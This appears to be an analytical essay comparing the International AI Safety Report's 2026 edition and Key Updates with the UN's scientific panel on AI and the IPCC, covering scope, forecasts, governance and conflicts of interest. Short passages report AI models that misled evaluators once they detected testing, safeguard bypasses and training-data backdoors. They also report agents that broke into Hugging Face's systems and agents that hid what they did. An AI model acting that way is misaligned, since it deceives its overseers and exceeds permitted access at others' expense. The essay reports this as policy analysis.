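Bengio and colleagues define "emerging risks" as those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and note that some already cause documented harm. The edition still covers present harms such as voice-cloning scams and intimate images made without consent.

The definition does not explain the choice of subjects well. Scammers do not need the most advanced model to imitate someone's voice. *Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material are modified image generators that anyone can download, and open models generally trail the frontier. Electricity demand, by contrast, comes partly from enormous training runs that only the leading developers can afford. The definition alone would justify a section on the environment at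 least as well as one on fraud.

Bengio does not say whom he consulted about the new focus or what they asked for. In his foreword he also argues that rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high. According to the introduction, policymakers face the hardest choice between acting too early and waiting too long where scientific understanding is thinnest. This is a good reason to study the frontier closely, but thin evidence leaves more to the writers' judgement. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that for some of these risks the evidence consists of modelling exercises, laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

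The 2026 edition was meant to complement the work of the UN's scientific panel, but no one could be sure what the panel would cover, because the General Assembly appointed its members nine days after the edition came out. The panel's preliminary report, released on 1 July 2026, covers some of the subjects that Bengio had dropped. Its seven subject areas include environmental implications and human rights, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). The headings do not mention bias, privacy or copyright, which may come under broader ones. The panel also covers AI science, economic effects and autonomy, as the 2026 edition does, so dropping subjects reduced the overlap without removing it. For the five months between the two reports, neither the edition nor the panel provided a current assessment of the dropped subjects.

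The founding statement from Bletchley Park did not specify which harms to cover, so the mandate permits the narrower scope but does not require it. Bengio and colleagues instead cite the Bletchley Declaration, which names misuse, control and cybersecurity as risks that arise at the frontier of AI. They also note that it recognised wider concerns, including human rights, fairness and privacy. The narrower edition is closer to the summit's main emphasis, but the first edition was also within the mandate.

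The narrowing seems to have attracted little public criticism. The closest thing to such criticism is Ireland's dissent to the Interim Report, almost two years earlier. Some readers may not have noticed the change, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) listed the environment among the threats the new edition covers.

A critic could reasonably object that a government that wants to know whether AI discriminates against job applicants, or how much water and power it uses, now has to go back to an edition whose evidence stops in 2024. Bengio could have avoided this by including a page on each dropped subject that pointed to newer reviews.

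### Scenarios and forecasts for 2030

According to the key findings of the first edition, AI progress in the coming months and years could be anything from slow to extremely rapid. The 2026 edition also leaves these possibilities open, but it describes what each would look like.

The OECD developed four scenarios from published evidence and expert opinion, and worked with Bengio's team to fit them into the chapter on capabilities. Its *Exploring Possible AI Trajectories through 2030* (2026) contains the full analysis.

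| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with a lot of human help | Passenger aircraft, whose speed levelled off at 500 knots |
| Progress slows | Are useful assistants that can use a computer and correct some of their own mistakes | Antibiotics, which became harder to discover after the 1960s |
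| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that might take people a month, under broad human direction | Moore's law, under which computing power on chips doubled about every two years |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive work, but mostly lag behind them at physical work | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible, and the chapter gives no probabilities for them. A minister can use the scenarios to check whether a policy would work in very different futures, but not to decide which future to prepare for first.

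The Forecasting Research Institute supplied numbers for narrower questions. It asked experts, for example, how well AI models would do on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished problems that mathematicians wrote to test AI. The experts saw a 50 percent chance that models would solve 55 percent of the undergraduate-level problems by 2027 and 75 percent by 2030. When the edition was written, OpenAI's GPT-5 had solved about 25 percent of the whole set, which also includes much harder problems. On another question, the median forecast was that AI would use 7.4 percent of US electricity by the end of 2030. The chapter does not include the number of experts who answered or how the institute chose them.

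The chapter also uses a pilot study on whether AI could greatly speed up its own development. Participants estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six from 2018 to 2024. Specialists in AI forecasting gave a median of 20 percent. "Superforecasters", generalists with a strong record of prediction, gave 8 percent. The estimate rose to 18 percent assuming that AI outperforms human researchers on month-long projects. Bengio and colleagues do not make clear whose estimate rose, but it was presumably the superforecasters', since 18 percent is below the specialists' median.

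These forecasts improve on phrases such as "some experts" because readers can see how far apart two groups are and later check which was right. The forecasts could easily be wrong, and most of the edition still uses the vaguer wording.

### A shorter report

Bengio and his team made the new edition, which has 220 pages and 1,451 references, considerably quicker to read than the first. The conclusion begins on page 146 instead of page 214, and the executive summary is three pages long instead of ten. Each section covers changes since January 2025, gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. Only the coverage of changes is new, since Bengio had already described the other two as additions to the first edition.

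The UK government published the first edition's executive summary in Arabic, Chinese, French, Russian and Spanish, the official UN languages besides English. The translations appeared on 18 February 2025, almost three weeks after the report and a week after the Paris summit for which Bengio and his team had prepared it. The government's web page for that edition is now labelled "withdrawn" only because the report moved to its own website.

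### The Key Updates

Both full editions cover evidence up to about two months before publication. Because of this delay, Bengio had to add a note about OpenAI's o3 to the first. The team did not shorten the delay for the 2026 edition, which uses evidence published before December 2025, but tried instead to fill the much longer gap between editions.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2025) argued in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that the updates were needed because AI was changing too fast for a yearly report, and because people get used to new abilities so quickly that they lose track of how fast AI is improving. When the first edition appeared, reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, were a recent development with uncertain implications. Nine months later, millions of people used them every day and no longer found them remarkable.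 A regular record can correct for this even if it contains little that specialists don't know.

*First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) came out on 15 October 2025. It covered what the new reasoning models could do and what this meant for biological weapons, cyberattacks, jobs and human oversight of AI. Eighteen people wrote it, including the two lead writers. One of its more worrying findings was that some models in laboratory tests detected that they were being evaluated and produced misleading answers.

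The Second Key Update, written by thirteen people, followed on 25 November and covered safeguards and risk management. In it, Bengio and colleagues reported that skilled attackers could still get past a model's safeguards within ten attempts about half the time, and that as few as 250 malicious documents in a model's training data could be enough to make it misbehave when it receives a particular prompt. They left societal resilience for the full report.

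The updates are much shorter than the full editions and seem to have had a lighter review. Both list the government-nominated panel and the same 23 Senior Advisers. But the first update names only five people who commented, the second names only three, and neither lists any company or civil society group as a reviewer. The 2026 edition had more than a hundred outside reviewers.

The one piece of evidence that organisations did take part is the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *First key update* (2025), which names four Australian organisations as contributors. However, the same four reviewed the 2026 edition, and the department revised the page in June 2026, so it may have copied the list from its page on that edition.

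It was reasonable to accept a lighter review for the sake of speed, but even the updates were not fully current when published. The first update stated that the best models could solve over 60 percent of the problems in a well-known test of software engineering. By the day of publication the figure was over 70 percent, as the Chair's office admitted in the press release, PR Newswire's *First Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025).

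The second update had a different limitation. It appeared only days before the cut-off for the 2026 edition, so it could add little to what the full report would soon contain. Both include the finding, for example, that at least 12 companies had published frameworks for managing the risks of their most advanced models. In the press release, PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025), Bengio said the aim was to give decision-makers timely information "in advance of" the second edition. The information the update gave them was mostly an early version of one chapter.

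Updates to the series became more necessary after February 2026 because AI progress sped up. The Australian page, last revised on 1 June 2026, still lists only two updates since January 2025. The contract that paid the writers had ended in March, which may fully explain the lack of further updates.

### How fast the figures age

The best-known measure of the length of tasks that AI can handle comes from METR, an American nonprofit that tests AI models. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then find the task length at which a model succeeds a given share of the time.

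In its list of key developments, the 2026 edition puts this length at about half an hour for coding tasks that AI agents can complete "reliably", meaning 80 percent of the time, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the best public models at up to 27 hours. The more than fiftyfold difference is misleading because the 27 hours are for tasks that a model completes only half the time.

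The 2026 edition also gives less prominent figures for a 50 percent success rate. The limit is just over two hours in one passage and two and a half hours in another. At this threshold, AI improved roughly tenfold in a little over a year.

Even the tenfold figure is approximate, because METR changed the tasks. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so they could not show how well a model would do on a project lasting several days. METR was therefore adding longer tasks the month the 2026 edition came out. Kinniment and colleagues used a newer, harder set of tasks with answers that a computer can check.

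The 2026 edition's estimate of the trend is also out of date. It said that the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every seven months. At that rate, two hours in August 2025 would have grown to about nine hours by November 2026. METR now finds a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The edition also lists "independently executing multiday projects" among the things most experts agreed AI could not do, yet 27 hours is more than three working days. The OECD's first scenario, in which capabilities stay largely unchanged after 2025, has already proved wrong.

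The edition's warnings have held up better than its numbers. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how far progress would carry over to work whose quality is hard to assess. This is still a problem. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor, who helped write the 2026 edition, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

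With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that AI can manage grows by almost half in the two months between the report's cut-off and its publication, and about tenfold in a year. An annual report can't keep such a figure current, but the team could print the date of the underlying tests beside each one and keep current values on the website, which would take far less work than another Key Update.

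## How the arrangement compares with the IPCC and the UN's scientific panel

Sunak modelled his proposal on the IPCC, but governments have less control over the report that came out of it. They approve the IPCC's most widely read text line by line, while they can only comment on drafts of the International AI Safety Report. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs. The Assembly appoints the panel's members but does not approve its text.

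| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN Scientific Panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who created it | Two UN bodies, in 1988 | The UK, with the support of the countries at Bletchley Park, in 2023 | The UN General Assembly, in 2025 |
| Who picks the authors | Scientists whom governments elect, mainly from government nominations | The Chair, whom a UK minister appoints | The General Assembly, from the Secretary-General's list |
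| Do governments approve the text? | Yes, the summary line by line | No | No |
| How often it reports | Every six or seven years | About once a year, with two Key Updates in 2025 | Once a year from 2027, with briefs in between |
| Who pays | Mainly governments, through voluntary contributions | The UK government | The UN's existing budget and voluntary donors |

### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

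In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, describes how the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity divide work between governments and experts. Governments help define the questions, review drafts and approve the summaries for policymakers. Experts assess the evidence, write the reports and are responsible for the scientific conclusions.

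A full IPCC report can run to thousands of pages, and governments accept it as a whole without debating the wording. Delegates go through its Summary for Policymakers, which is a few dozen pages long, sentence by sentence, and a sentence stands only if no government objects. The lead authors attend and can resist wording that contradicts the full report. Governments can therefore make a finding vaguer or remove it, but they cannot easily make it false. For example, a 2014 report on cutting emissions included charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. Governments removed the charts from the summary at a session in Berlin that April, but the charts stayed in the full report.

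This procedure commits governments to the findings. A government that has approved every sentence of a summary cannot easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists, and its negotiators can start climate talks from an agreed account of the science. The 29 governments on the International AI Safety Report's advisory panel have made no such commitment, so any of them could reject a finding without contradicting itself.

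The most obvious drawback is the time it takes. Oweke puts the IPCC's cycle at six to seven years and the biodiversity body's at three. A six-year assessment of AI published in February 2026 would have started in early 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT. Most of a cycle is spent on writing and review, so dropping the approval session would not by itself let the IPCC publish every year. But Oweke adds that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

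The other drawback is caution, because every government has something close to a veto. *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) describes line-by-line approval by governments as the IPCC's most serious independence problem, ahead of funding.

Under IPCC rules, a US administration that disliked the 2026 report could have delayed its summary or bargained for weaker sentences. The UK's rules allowed it only to withhold its name, and the report came out on time. However, a veto would have given American officials a reason to stay and argue, and their eventual approval would have carried more weight than having their country listed as a supporter. The UK's choice still seems better for a subject that changes this quickly.

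### How the UN set up its panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence on 26 August 2025 through resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Under the resolution, the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. It can also publish shorter briefs on particular themes. Military uses of AI are outside its scope.

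The resolution also created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments and others at which the panel presents its report. The International AI Safety Report has no such guaranteed audience and has relied on whichever country hosts the next AI summit to provide one.

The General Assembly adopted the resolution by consensus, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*, so the United States did not force a vote on it. Six months later, the United States voted against the panel's list of members.

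More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. Secretary-General António Guterres chose a list of candidates, and the General Assembly appointed all of them on 12 February 2026. Members serve for three years. No more than two can share a nationality or an employer, and UN staff cannot join. Members serve in a personal capacity, whereas the UK's rules for its advisory panel leave open whether members speak for their governments or for themselves. The UN panel's members may be less independent in practice than the rule implies, since the Russian member is a managing director at Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, and chairs Russia's national commission on AI ethics.

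At their first meeting, on 3 March, the members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Ressa is a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* page lists 40 members with 37 nationalities. Eight of the members are African. The range is much wider than among the 2026 edition's writers, at least 29 of whom work for organisations in North America or Europe. Nationality exaggerates the difference, though, because some of the panel's African members also work in those regions. Adji Bousso Dieng of Senegal works at Princeton, Rita Orji of Nigeria at a Canadian university and Mennatallah El-Assady of Egypt in Zürich.

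Companies have a smaller role in the International AI Safety Report than in the UN panel's report. No writer or Senior Adviser of the 2026 edition lists an AI developer as an employer, and companies only comment on drafts. Four of the UN panel's members, a tenth of the total, work for Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and Salesforce, and they help write its report. Oweke doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence with these members. They know things that academics do not, but the UK's approach gets much of the same knowledge without giving companies a say in the conclusions.

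### How forty people agree on a text

Bengio and Ressa explained the panel's methods to the General Assembly on 19 June 2026, according to an automatic transcript, UN Transcripts' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members split into seven working groups by subject. Members could read the other groups' drafts and attend their meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. In April they met in Madrid, where they agreed on the report's structure and set up a smaller group to handle urgent editorial decisions.

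In Madrid they also discussed what to do if one member's strong objection to a conclusion held up the whole report. They decided that each member would read the finished text and either sign off or refuse, and nobody refused. The report would have recorded any refusal at the end, but one person could not have blocked the majority's view.

Bengio could settle any dispute over the International AI Safety Report himself. He has much less power on the UN panel, because he shares the chair and has to persuade his colleagues.

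The drawback is that the panel's procedure produces some of the same caution as the IPCC's, although scientists do the bargaining instead of governments. Ressa told the General Assembly that when 40 people must agree, "you build toward the center", and that the report was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Tucker and colleagues complain that the result hides disagreement. They write that the preliminary report notes that "no member endorses every point" but presents a smooth consensus, although documenting disagreement is part of the panel's job. The 2026 edition has a milder form of the same fault, because it often gives two opposing views without indicating how many people hold each.

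The UN panel had to invent its procedures while it was writing, because the resolution contains almost none. Oweke traces this to a dispute over independence. Developing countries wanted governments to have a loose administrative link to the panel and more say in nominations, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The two sides could not agree on detailed principles, so they settled for a vague text. At the IPCC, a plenary of governments sets the rules. Outsiders can learn more about who decides what from the UK's 33 paragraphs on the AI Safety Report than from the UN resolution, even though most of those paragraphs formally lapsed in 2025.

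The UN staffs the panel's secretariat, which its Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates under Amandeep Gill. Oweke writes that member states had been unwilling to give that office the job and preferred a wider group of UN agencies. According to the FAQ, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings. The UK government has made a similar promise about its own secretariat.

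### What the UN panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its *Preliminary Report* on 1 July 2026, less than four months after the panel first met. According to the report's web page, its central warning is that current safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. In the press release, quoted by Xinhua, Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm. The first full annual report is due for the next Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

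Like the Bletchley report, the panel's report makes no recommendations. Bengio told the General Assembly that recommendations would quickly politicise the panel. Some governments did want them. The main group of developing countries asked whether the report would contain "concrete and actionable recommendations", and China hoped the report's recommendations would be practical. India wanted the panel to avoid prescribing policy and warned against focusing only on risks.

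On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published its first brief, about an incident that summer in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), sets out three conditions for losing control of an AI system: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three had come together that summer in a real system, not a laboratory.

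The brief attributes the break-in partly to neglect of basic cybersecurity. It describes a more serious possibility, that current training methods lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not accept the uncertainty as evidence that people will be able to control these systems.

The press release is more dramatic, saying that the traditional model of safeguarding "is unravelling". On the same day, some panel members told reporters in New York that people should talk about AI risk more calmly (New Vision, *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks*, 2026). Joëlle Barral, a member who works for Google DeepMind, said that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Bengio wanted to separate what scientists know from what they can only plausibly extrapolate, on which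 experts still disagree.

The brief plays the same role for the UN as the Key Updates did for the Bletchley series in 2025, and it has a similar weakness. Oweke points out that briefs get less scrutiny than annual reports, and the panel issued this one as an "advance unedited version".

### Whether the world needs two assessments

Before the UN panel existed, some researchers, including Hadrien Pouget and Claire Dennis in 2024, favoured a broad UN process alongside a narrower, faster report by experts. Having both makes sense if a small team is quicker than the UN but lacks its legitimacy and broad representation.

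The UN panel has been faster than this argument assumes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had suggested that the panel's working groups publish twice a year and release extra reports on urgent subjects. The panel has not adopted the whole scheme, but the Hugging Face brief is the kind of extra report the paper proposed. If the UN can respond to an incident within the same summer, speed is a weaker reason for keeping a separate report.

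Scope is another possible reason for having both assessments, but they overlap more in practice than in theory. The UN panel covers subjects that the 2026 edition dropped, such as the environment. But Tucker and colleagues find that the panel's preliminary report emphasizes frontier AI and catastrophic risk, as the 2026 edition does, and gives much less attention to the harms and inequalities of existing systems. Governments that care most about discrimination or surveillance could have two international assessments and still find little on those subjects.

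At the June briefing, the UK's delegate asked how the panel would avoid duplicating other work "such as the International AI Safety Report". The panel's FAQ answers in general terms that the panel fills a gap "no existing body currently addresses" and does continuing work, unlike "one-off reports or time-limited initiatives". The last phrase does not describe the Bletchley series well, because the series had produced two full editions, an interim one and two updates before the UN panel had published anything. The FAQ also cites the panel's membership and its formal link to the Global Dialogue, which are stronger grounds for distinguishing the two.

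The question of duplication is also a question of authority. Brazil, which has a seat on the Bletchley report's advisory panel, told the briefing that the UN was the most legitimate forum for global discussions on AI and warned against fragmentation. In February, Guterres had said that the UN panel would let all countries take part on an equal footing "regardless of their technological capacity", as Euronews (2026) reported. This difference is important for the more than 160 UN members that have no seat on the Bletchley panel. Oweke goes further, arguing that if the UN panel fails to command authority, no other institution has the same combination of scope, representation and weight.

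Governments have reason to support the UN panel and also to keep a second report. The panel is new, depends partly on donors, and becomes more cautious as its membership grows. If it stalls, governments will still have the other report. Comparing the two may also reveal mistakes in either.

The check works only if the two are reasonably independent, and so far they are not. Ressa told the General Assembly that her panel had "relied upon" the International AI Safety Report's synthesis of impacts and risks and would cite it. This was sensible for a group with a few months to write its first report, but it means that where the two agree, they do so partly because the panel drew on the Safety Report.

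### One chair for both

The UN panel elected Bengio on 3 March 2026, and his last documented term as Chair of the Bletchley report ended on 31 March, so he may have held both posts for only four weeks. The connection still matters because he led the 2026 edition and then co-led a report that drew on the series.

Bengio's role in both bodies has practical advantages. He knows what the first body covered, how long each stage takes and which companies answer questions. He can also steer the UN panel away from repeating work. Two chairs competing for attention might have exaggerated their differences.

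The main drawback of Bengio's role in both bodies is that readers may count his judgement twice. Tucker and colleagues observe that the emphases of the UN panel's preliminary report "mirror the research agendas" of some of the panel's most prominent members. They do not name Bengio or question anyone's integrity, but they ask the panel to explain how it chose and ranked its topics. The 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, whose scope Bengio decided, also lacks this explanation. He cannot decide the UN panel's scope alone, so a similar emphasis there may mean that many experts share his priorities, or that he persuaded other members as co-chair.

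The two panels have other links too. Balaraman Ravindran is India's nominee to the Bletchley panel and a member of the UN panel. Gill, who coordinates the UN panel's secretariat, is the UN's nominee to the Bletchley panel. Mila, which had the contract for the Bletchley report's writers, has announced that several members of its community contributed to the UN report. The UK's delegate asked how panellists and non-panellists had shared the drafting. Ressa described it as collective but did not explain what the non-panellists had written.

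Ressa also answered the UK about the Bletchley report. As the chair began to close the session, she asked for one more minute, called the report a very significant source of scientific knowledge and consensus, and told delegates to read it. Her endorsement carries more weight than Bengio's would have, although the two work closely together.

### The UN panel's donors

Under the resolution, the UN supports the panel from existing resources, and outside donors can add voluntary contributions if these are public. Tucker and colleagues report that the panel names four donors: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. They criticise the panel for not disclosing the amounts or any conditions attached to them. Candidates must disclose conflicts of interest, and members must keep doing so, but the panel has not published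 their declarations.

The criticism became sharper in September, when *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an investigation for the British news site Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, companies whose technology it assesses. According to the headline, the UN acknowledged "conflicts" of interest in response. A conflict of interest is a reason to look for bias, but it does not prove bias. The panel had published its harsh brief about OpenAI's agents four days before the article appeared, which is some evidence that it was not protecting the company.

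At least one donor has a known financial connection to a developer. The Omidyar Network announced in 2024 that it had bought Anthropic shares, according to a Guardian disclosure quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative American outlet. The size of the investment is not public, and the purchase may not have put money into Anthropic, because the seller may have been an earlier investor.

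Ahmed's accusation is against the UN panel. Bengio has led both the panel and the International AI Safety Report, but that alone doesn't make the accusation apply to the report. The UK government pays for the report, and none of the UN panel's four named donors appears in the report's published contracts. There are separate unanswered questions about the report, concerning the UK's unpublished conflicts assessment and the UK's grant to LawZero.

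The IPCC handles conflicts of interest better than either AI body, though not very openly. Its authors disclose their interests confidentially, and a standing committee reviews the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues prefer the practice of the European Medicines Agency, which publishes individual declarations in a searchable database. Either AI body could adopt the agency's practice without changing anything else about how it works.

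### The 2026 edition in New Delhi and after

PR Newswire had announced that the 2026 edition would inform the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where the UK and India presented it, but the summit's main text, its declaration, does not mention the International AI Safety Report. The Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) lists 87 countries and two international organisations as endorsers, including the United States, China and nearly every country on the report's advisory panel. The declaration welcomes or takes note of many voluntary charters, platforms and playbooks.

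The summit declaration probably does not mention the report because the report did not fit the agenda. India organised the summit around access to AI, skills and economic growth, and Brookings described it as a turn away from "AI safety" as the organising theme. The declaration's one short section on security recognises "industry-led voluntary measures" and agrees that understanding the subject better "remains important". American pressure at the summit does not explain the omission. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft of 10 February, is almost the same as the final text and does not mention the report either. Somebody may have removed a reference from an earlier draft.

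The report's omission from the New Delhi text may not be much of a loss. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the industry, called the text "another round of generic voluntary promises" in Free Malaysia Today's *Global summit calls for secure trustworthy robust AI* (2026). She took the American endorsement as a sign that the industry approved of the text. Still, governments at Bletchley Park had resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of AI risks. In New Delhi, most of the same governments had a new 220-page report that attempted to provide one, but their text did not mention it.

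The UN has made more use of the report. The UN panel's preliminary report relied on it, and so brought some of its findings to the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, where the audience included countries that have no seat on the Bletchley panel. Ressa did not specify which edition the UN panel had used. It was probably the 2026 one, at least in part, since the UN panel started work a month after that edition came out.

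But influence on another assessment is easier to trace than influence on a law or a budget. A minister who changes a policy because of the report has no reason to cite it. The ban on recommendations makes such effects even harder to trace, because there is no list of proposals to compare with what governments later did.

### A third edition and a permanent home

The public commitments about the report's future, most of which date from 2025, do not include a date or a chair for a third edition, or a deadline for choosing the "suitable long-term international home" that is meant to take over from the UK.

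Read literally, the UK's promise to provide the secretariat is still in force, because it lasts until the countries agree on a home for it. In June 2026 the UK's delegate called the report one of the "existing processes" that the UN panel should work alongside, so the government evidently did not consider the series finished. But the department that commissioned the report no longer exists, and the writers' contract and Bengio's last documented term have expired.

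Each possible host for the report has a serious drawback. The OECD already has a nominee on the advisory panel and developed the scenarios in the 2026 edition, but China is not a member. China is also outside the international network of national AI safety institutes, one of the forums whose talks the UK said in 2025 would inform the choice of host. Moving the report to either body would risk losing China, the only leading AI power that still has a nominee on the report's panel.

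Moving the report to the UN would keep China involved and add the countries that were not at Bletchley Park, but it would make it harder for the United States, which voted against the UN panel, to return. Oweke describes UN agencies as competing for mandates and shrinking donations, which is a poor setting for a small team with an annual deadline. The UN would also have to explain why it needed two scientific reports on AI when its own panel already has the wider mandate.

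Leaving the report with the UK would be the least disruptive choice, and it is the default if nobody decides otherwise. The 2026 edition took about a year from the start of planning to publication. The next AI summit is due in Geneva in 2027, so a third edition on the same schedule would need a chair, a budget and a team well before then. The UN panel's future is also uncertain, because under resolution 79/325 the General Assembly may decide, in a review that begins in 2027, whether the panel continues in its present form.
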